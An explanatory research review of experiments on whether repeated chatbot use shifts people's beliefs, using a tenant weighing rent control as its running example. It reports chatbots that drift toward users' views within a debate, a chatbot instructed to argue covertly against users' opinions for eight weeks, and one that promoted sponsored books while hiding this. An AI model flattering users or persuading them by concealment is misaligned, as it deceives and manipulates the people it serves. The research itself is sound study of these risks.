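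Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers learned to discount the AI once they had noticed it was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, they looked at questions where Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right one. After such a question, the rate at which people followed Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0 and 59.1 per cent). People who resist persuasion once are probably harder to persuade in general, but that should have lowered the figure for human persuaders too.

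The AI's style may have contributed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, used as a grader, counted an average of 5.3 repetitive rhetorical features per Claude conversation and 3.1 per human one. Quiz takers may have grown suspicious of this repetitive style, as readers of the microcredit interview did of a repeated statement.

Each question was new, so this experiment tested a repeated source over a single quiz, not a repeated claim. Its result counts against Morrin and colleagues' idea of growing trust, at least where the user can recognise bad answers. The tenant can do that with her tax form, because the tax office will tell her if it is wrong, but she gets no such correction on her opinion about rent control.

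### Picking up a bias from a machine

Repeated contact with an AI can increase its influence when people cannot check its answers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London, reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in all. In one, people briefly viewed sets of faces and judged whether each set was on the whole more happy or more sad. The first group leaned slightly towards "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated the lean. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers over many rounds began to lean towards "sad" themselves, even in judgments they made before seeing its answers.

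Glickman and Sharot found less of this amplification when people interacted with other people. They also report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

The faces changed from round to round while the bias stayed the same, so the experiment tested a repeated slant, not a repeated claim. It measured perceptual judgments rather than truth ratings or attitudes. Participants learned the bias over a series of rounds, so the result does not show how much of it would remain after a week away from the algorithm.

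The contrast with the quiz suggests that a slight bias on a question without a clear answer may have a more lasting influence than a plain falsehood, because the user never gets a reason to distrust it. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The algorithm gave answers without arguments and wasn't instructed to persuade, while Claude argued for its position.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

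The largest of these experiments varied the number of sessions and the character of the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults chat with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later. About nine in ten people finished each study.

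The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned participants to a version, to personal topics or British policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. The study therefore mostly compares warmer and colder versions of the same AI.

After the first session, participants rated the warmer versions of the AI 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. After the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But participants' sadness when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

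The difference in how helpful people found the warmer and colder versions did not change over the month, but their sense that the AI understood them fell. Neither result suggests that people come to rate an AI more highly just because they keep talking to it, although the researchers did not ask whether participants believed what it told them.

The result most relevant to accumulation concerns beliefs about AI itself. After a month, people who had talked with warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher than the others on a scale measuring belief that AI really is conscious, based on questions about feelings, self-awareness and pain. In the single-conversation study, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. The warm versions were more likely to express emotion and claim experiences of their own, so their users repeatedly encountered something like the same implied claim.

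A month of conversations had more than five times the measured effect of a single conversation, but the two results are not directly comparable. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and they measured the single conversation's effect a month later, but the month's effect just after the last conversation. If 40 per cent of a shift survives a month, as in the persuasion experiments, the single conversation would have moved people by about 2.2 points on the day. The month's effect would then be little more than twice as large.

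With the same fading, twenty weekday sessions of 2.2 points each would have added up to about 30 points under the simple formula. The observed 4.9 points suggest that later sessions added much less than the first. This is only a rough check, because the starting estimate may really be zero, but participants' views of their own AI fit the same pattern. They rated the warmer versions about 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool, a difference that was present after a week and did not grow.

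Half the participants spent the month discussing British policy. Kirk and colleagues report only outcomes about the AI, people's relationship with it and their wellbeing, so the trial does not show whether twenty conversations changed anyone's mind about a policy.

### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used data from a trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

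The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.) Nearly all of the change came from the people who had talked about personal matters or whatever they liked:

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
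| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Using ChatGPT for a month did not by itself change people's preferences, which shifted only among those who had used it for personal conversations.

However, the groups already differed before the first chat. The share of people choosing AI was 11 points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal one. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce so wide a gap. Dropout is a likelier cause, since the researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. People who disliked telling a machine about their lives may have left the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, but that cannot correct for every difference between those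 who stayed and those who left.

They also measured preferences only at the beginning and end of the month, so the fourth week may have added nothing. Their short experiments suggest that one conversation can shift preferences substantially. After sharing an emotional experience with an AI for five minutes, 70.1 per cent of participants said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. This 25-point gap is not comparable with the month's results because the question was different and came straight after the chat.

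The trial exposed participants repeatedly to the same source, not the same claim, and measured whom they said they would turn to. The result could still matter for the tenant's opinions, because a person who takes more of her questions to a chatbot and fewer to friends hears more from the chatbot and less from people who might contradict it.

A trial with an AI-free comparison group can separate the effect of a chatbot from that of a daily routine. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group use a companion chatbot and another play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, then checked four weeks later whether people had carried on. It examined people's social lives and how human the chatbot seemed, but not their opinions.

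The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | People | Dose | Compared with | What repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and colleagues | 770 | 4 weekly chats | No group without AI | Source and subject, new arguments | Little movement in conviction |
| Liu and colleagues | 888 | 10 questions in one quiz | Human persuaders, or no persuader | Source | Claude's lead fell from 13 points to about 4 |
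| Glickman and Sharot | 1,401 in all | Many rounds of judgments | Interaction with other people | Source and slant | People took on the algorithm's bias |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 20 weekday chats | Colder versions, and 1,506 people with one chat | Source and manner | Belief that AI is conscious 4.9 points higher, against 0.9 after one chat |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 | 28 daily chats | Non-personal topics | Source | Choosing AI for personal issues up 11.6 points, against a fall of 1.2 |

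### Language models in place of people

None of these experiments repeated the same claim to the same people, so they don't test the tenant's case. Some researchers have taken an easier approach and tested whether language models themselves show the illusory truth effect. If the models behaved like people, researchers could simulate a year of conversations in an afternoon.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) made the first serious attempt at such an experiment. They compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by giving questionnaires to GPT-3, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Both groups rated 32 statements for interest, sentiment, importance or truth, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. The simulation cost about $200.

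The researchers fitted the same equation to both:

repeated rating = new rating + offset + tilt × (new rating − 3.5)

The offset is how much repetition raises the rating of a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, and the tilt is how much that gain changes with each additional point in the statement's initial rating. People's truth ratings had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, so a statement they rated 2 when it was new gained about half a point from repetition, and one they rated 5 gained almost nothing. GPT-3's truth ratings had an offset of 0.54 and a similar tilt. Neither people nor GPT-3 rated repeated statements as more interesting, cheerful or important.

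The resemblance is striking, but GPT-3 had no memory of the first questionnaire. Griffin and colleagues had to include its earlier ratings in the second one, so it had the full record available when it answered. This kind of simulation leaves out forgetting between sessions. GPT-3 also disagreed with people about individual statements. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, while people gave it an average of 2.0.

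Results differ even among later models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tried to separate the illusory truth effect from mere exposure, the tendency to respond more favourably to anything familiar, which should raise ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment alike. The study had four small models act as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in all five, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings across the four measures.

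| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues measured how much higher models rated repeated statements than new ones. They count Gemma as showing illusory truth, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen as showing mere exposure. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings. The posts surrounding a statement accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself.

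They recommend Gemma as the closest stand-in for people. But repetition also raised Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment, and Griffin and colleagues' human participants showed no such gains. Researchers can only tell which model resembles people by comparing it with human results, and there are none for fifty conversations over a year. A researcher simulating the tenant would find that repetition matters if they used Gemma, but not if they used GPT-5 nano.

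These experiments are better evidence about the chatbot than about the user. Bouleimen and colleagues cite research by Geng and colleagues that found a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. If the tenant keeps telling her chatbot in one long conversation that rent caps drive landlords away, the chatbot may adopt her view and repeat it to her as its own.

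## Ordinary chatbot use over weeks

In the experiments with repeated sessions, researchers decided how often people talked to a chatbot and usually what they talked about, but in ordinary use people decide these things themselves. The tenant will hear the case against rent control fifty times in a year only if she raises the subject fifty times and the chatbot leans the same way each time. A large experiment on how ordinary use affects people's opinions appeared in November 2026, but its result is hard to interpret without some idea of how often a claim recurs in practice.

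### How often people raise the same subject

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on Princeton's CITP Blog, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on how pollsters ask. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11 per cent of registered voters reported using chatbots for this. Far more Americans, 65 per cent, say they see AI-written summaries in search engines at least sometimes.

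These figures count people, so someone who once asked where two candidates stood on tariffs counts the same as someone who asks every evening. Elections also fill the news for months, and a user probably asks about any single policy much less often than about an election.

As an invented example, suppose each user asks a chatbot ten questions a day, and one question in 500 touches on rent control. Over eight weeks, a user would ask 560 questions and raise rent control about once on average. If such questions came up at random, about a third of users would never raise it, and only one in ten would raise it three times or more. In reality the questions would cluster, because a tenant facing a ballot measure might ask every week while most users never ask. The average over all users would therefore be a poor estimate of how often that tenant asks.

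### Whether the answer is the same next time

If the tenant does ask again, she may not get the same answer. The Princeton researchers tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

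Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with the same settings did. The researchers describe this as a 20 per cent increase over the usual variation, which implies that two answers with the same settings differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. For questions about local election news, two such answers were at least a full point apart 24 per cent of the time. The extension also kept the wording of its questions fixed, so people who reword their questions from week to week probably get more varied answers.

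A slight lean is hard to detect amid that much variation. If the lean were 0.1 standard deviations, the average of thirty answers would still vary by chance about as much as the lean itself. Over a year, the tenant would see some answers tilted slightly towards builders, some tilted slightly towards tenants and some not tilted at all, with only a small surplus on one side.

Developers also change their products. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. Before the election, ChatGPT had recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Afterwards it named a better match in 34 of 616. The share of answers citing Democracy Works, the voting-information service that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78 per cent to zero.

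The questions may explain part of the change, since participants now asked whom they should have voted for, which no longer looks like a request for voting advice. The researchers call both sets of results preliminary, and AI models did the rating. Even so, a user who asked nearly the same thing in early and mid-November got answers based on different sources.

### A chatbot that moves towards its user

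The chatbot's answers may also change because of what the user says. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their own view and could search the web. A second group debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to take the opposite side. A third group did the same, but the researchers also gave GPT-4o their age, education, occupation and earlier opinions.

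The researchers measured how far the participants and the model had each moved on a five-point scale, in either direction. To find the model's final position, they gave it the conversation and asked it, like the participants, to rate its agreement with the topic.

| Group | Average change in people | Average change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 0.75 | |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
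| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The people who debated with a chatbot moved only 0.12 to 0.18 points more than those who read a statement, and with about 83 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Since the measure counts movement in either direction, some of the 0.75 is also just people giving a slightly different answer the second time. (The paper gives 259 as the number of people analysed, but the three groups add up to 249.)

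In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between the model's position and the participant's closed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the participant did. In the other 41, both moved equally, one side crossed over, or the gap stayed as wide as before. Each side was most likely to shift after the participant had told a personal story.

Some of GPT-4o's movement toward the participant may have been a drift back to its usual position rather than sycophancy. The researchers had instructed it to start on the side opposite the participant, which might not be the side it would take by default. If its usual position was nearer to the participant's, returning to it would look like deference.

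Other models show a similar pattern over a few turns. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models adopted users' positions more often as the conversation went on, but far more often with some users than with others. The rate rose from 48.2 per cent at the first turn to 81.9 per cent at the fifth with left-wing users, and from 8.8 to 18.6 per cent with radical-right users. A tenant who argues for rent control will probably hear agreement sooner than a landlord who argues against it.

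### Hearing one's own opinion again

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot in March that rent caps let her neighbours stay in their homes. By the fifth message it agrees and restates her opinion in better prose than hers. If the chatbot stores her view, it may do the same in June and September. She would then have read her own claim many times.

A chatbot that echoes a user's views does little to raise her ratings of how true they are, which is the usual measure of the effect. The comparison of people with GPT-3 showed that repetition barely raises the rating of a statement that people already think is true. Repetition matters most for claims she is unsure of, and a chatbot that echoes her brings up fewer of those.

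An echo could still make her more certain of her view as a whole, as Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues suggest, but one experiment is evidence against this. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their stated views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, while a comparison group talked with it about something non-political. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, for up to 21 days, and there was no sign of strengthening. But GPT-4 was following an instruction, and ordinary agreeableness may produce different answers. The experiment also does not show what months of agreement would do.

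Memory seems to carry only a little of the chatbot's echoing from one conversation to the next. In the first Princeton audit, switching memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. In the second, the shift was 0.08 and not statistically significant. This is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, whereas the model in the debate experiment moved more than a point on a five-point scale in a single conversation. So the tenant may have to persuade the chatbot again in each conversation, which would start with the chatbot's own lean and end nearer to hers.

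An agreeable chatbot can influence her without changing her mind. It repeats her claim and usually adds reasons for it, some of which will be new to her and possibly false. Her truth ratings of those reasons could rise while her attitude stays the same. She may also miss arguments that would have changed her mind. If a year of reading the local newspaper would have turned her against rent control, and the chatbot replaced the newspaper, then the chatbot affected her opinion in December. Surveys in January and December would still show no change. Only a comparison with people who kept their other sources could show this effect.

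### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Joshua Kalla, who ran the experiment with Fox News viewers with David Broockman, has tested the opposite of an echo. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued by stealth against the person's existing view on an economic policy, whenever the subject came up naturally
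- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change the person's mind

Kalla preregistered the experiment. The paper is a preprint, with Kalla as its only author.

In the first condition, to take an invented example, someone who opposed a higher minimum wage might ask for help with a café's budget and find, among the advice on rent and suppliers, a remark that better-paid staff leave less often. The user did not ask for the argument and has no particular reason to see it as one. This is much closer to the worry about the tenant's chatbot than an announced debate is. However, the slant was deliberate, so it was probably stronger than an ordinary model's.

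Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla puts the two effects at 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points exceed the roughly 14 that the usual bell-curve conversion gives, perhaps because many participants were close to the dividing line between yes and no.

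Kalla's abstract gives no confidence interval for the 0.034 effect, no count of how often the policy came up for each person, and no later survey. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and an unadjusted comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow this range, and dropout would widen it. Even an effect of 0.12 from eight weeks of stealth persuasion would be a third of the effect of one open conversation.

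### Explanations for the small effect

Four obvious explanations are that the arguments came up too rarely, each one was too weak, their effects didn't accumulate, or attitudes were the wrong thing to measure. The simple accumulation formula, with 40 per cent of any shift surviving a month, suggests which of these could produce so small an effect. The table compares Kalla's result with the effect predicted after eight weeks under various assumptions, in standard deviations.

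| How often a person meets the argument | Assumed effect of each meeting | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, equal gains | 0.36, like the overt conversation | 1.5 |
| Weekly, equal gains | 0.14, like the default history summaries | 0.60 |
| Weekly, gains shrinking as in the text-message study | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Once, halfway through | 0.25, like a 200-word persuasive message | 0.11 |
| Once, on the last day, and only one person in ten | 0.36 | 0.04 |
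| Kalla's measured effect | | 0.034 |

The 0.25 for a written message comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose British participants changed their views about 70 per cent as much after reading 200 words as after a conversation. The studies used different scales and samples, so the predictions are rough. But the third and last rows differ by a factor of five, and the third row already assumes that later meetings add very little.

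A failure of effects to accumulate therefore can't explain the result by itself. If the arguments had been spread evenly over the eight weeks and the effects of the weekly meetings had faded, about half of each gain would have remained at the end. Without any fading, the total would have been about 0.07, which is still tiny. Assuming that only the first meeting counts doesn't help either. One meeting of ordinary strength a month before the survey should have left an effect of about 0.11, which is inside the interval estimated above but near its edge.

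Rare exposure could easily explain the result. As the fifth row shows, this is the expected result if nine in ten people never saw the argument and the tenth saw a strong version just before the survey. The chatbot made the argument only when the policy came up, and most people may seldom have had a reason to mention it. If so, the experiment gives a good estimate of the effect of a stealth campaign on one policy in ordinary use, but almost no information about the effect on someone who hears the argument every week.

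Ordinary chatbot use also suits weak arguments, because a chatbot helping with a budget can add only a sentence or two on wages before the digression seems odd. *Just the Facts* (2026) suggests that such an aside would lose persuasive force if it left out evidence and reasoning. The experiment varied the instructions to an AI that argued people out of a conspiracy theory, and only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse than the standard one. An AI told to keep its replies short wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but did about as well. So much less text than a full debate can persuade people if it contains evidence, though a stealthy aside would be far shorter than 588 words.

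The same experiment helps to rule out the idea that the overt conversation worked better because it was overt. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than in the standard version. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade made conversations about British policies less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy, and a warning that the model was politically biased cut its effect by 28 per cent. If openness doesn't help, the overt conversation probably did more because it kept the person on one subject for several minutes, with far more evidence, and because the survey came soon after.

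The last explanation is that Kalla measured attitudes rather than belief in the claims. According to the curve from the text-message study, four encounters with the same claim would raise its truth rating by about 0.6 points on a six-point scale, but that need not change anyone's view of the policy. A null result on attitudes is therefore compatible with a full-sized illusory truth effect. Attitudes are the better measure for elections, but the experiment can't show whether repetition failed to increase belief in the claims or increased it without changing attitudes.

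I would attribute the total of 0.034 mostly to rare exposure and weak arguments together, because either could bring it that low and stealth by definition involves both.

 They also point to the same missing number, the count of how often each person met the argument.

### Kalla's conclusion and the case against it

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The criticism applies to some of Kalla's own earlier work. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Kalla and two colleagues assigned paid participants to chat for up to 500 seconds with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the chatbots changed more minds than campaign advertisements did. The participants chatted as part of a survey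 they had agreed to take, but few voters would start such a conversation on their own.

Kalla had raised the problem before, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, that paper concluded that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with political chatbots limits their real-world effect.

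Campaigns' experience gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm had sent over 3 million text messages in the 2026 election cycle, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. That is about 12 conversations per thousand messages. If each one moved support by Kalla's 21 points, the average over everyone who got a message would be about a quarter of a point. (The true figure per voter could be higher, because some people probably received several messages.)

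The same arithmetic also counts against Kalla's conclusion. A company that slants its chatbot does not need anyone's agreement to begin, so it reaches every user. Kalla's stealth effect of 1 point would be four times the quarter of a point from the text messages. Among a million users, that would mean about 10,000 changed answers on the policy instead of about 2,500. The overall shift toward a company's position could be smaller, because the 1 point may really be zero and because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, pushing supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company that wanted one result would gain only from people who did not already support it.

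Other writers have reached similar conclusions from the lack of visible effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more cautiously says only that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, also separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. A stealth chatbot falls between the two, because the user can inspect the argument but not the purpose behind it.

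The most serious objection to reading Kalla's result as evidence against accumulation is that the result is an average over all participants. The claim about the tenant concerns a person who returns to one subject repeatedly, and if such people are rare, a large effect on them would almost disappear from the average. If one participant in twenty raised the policy every week and her view shifted by 0.6 standard deviations as a result, while nobody else's view changed, the average shift would be only 0.03 standard deviations.

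There is also evidence that a hidden purpose can have a large effect when it concerns what the user came for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an eBook with the help of a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. When the chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books and conceal this, people chose one 40.7 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from random picking. A choice between unfamiliar books is much easier to influence than an opinion on economic policy, and people chose straight after the conversation. Still, the result suggests that concealment was not why Kalla's chatbot had so little effect. The tenant who asks about rent control the week before a vote is in some ways more like the person choosing a book than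 like the café owner asking about a budget.

Part of this question might be answerable with Kalla's data. People with the unmodified chatbot will also have raised the policy at their usual rate, so a researcher could compare people who raised it five times with the stealth chatbot to people who raised it five times with the unmodified one. If the gap between the two groups widened with each further mention, that would be the first direct sign of accumulation in ordinary use. The comparison could be biased, because a chatbot that slips in arguments about wages might lead people to mention wages more often. It would also need enough people who kept returning to the subject, and there may have been very few among the 3,160 participants.
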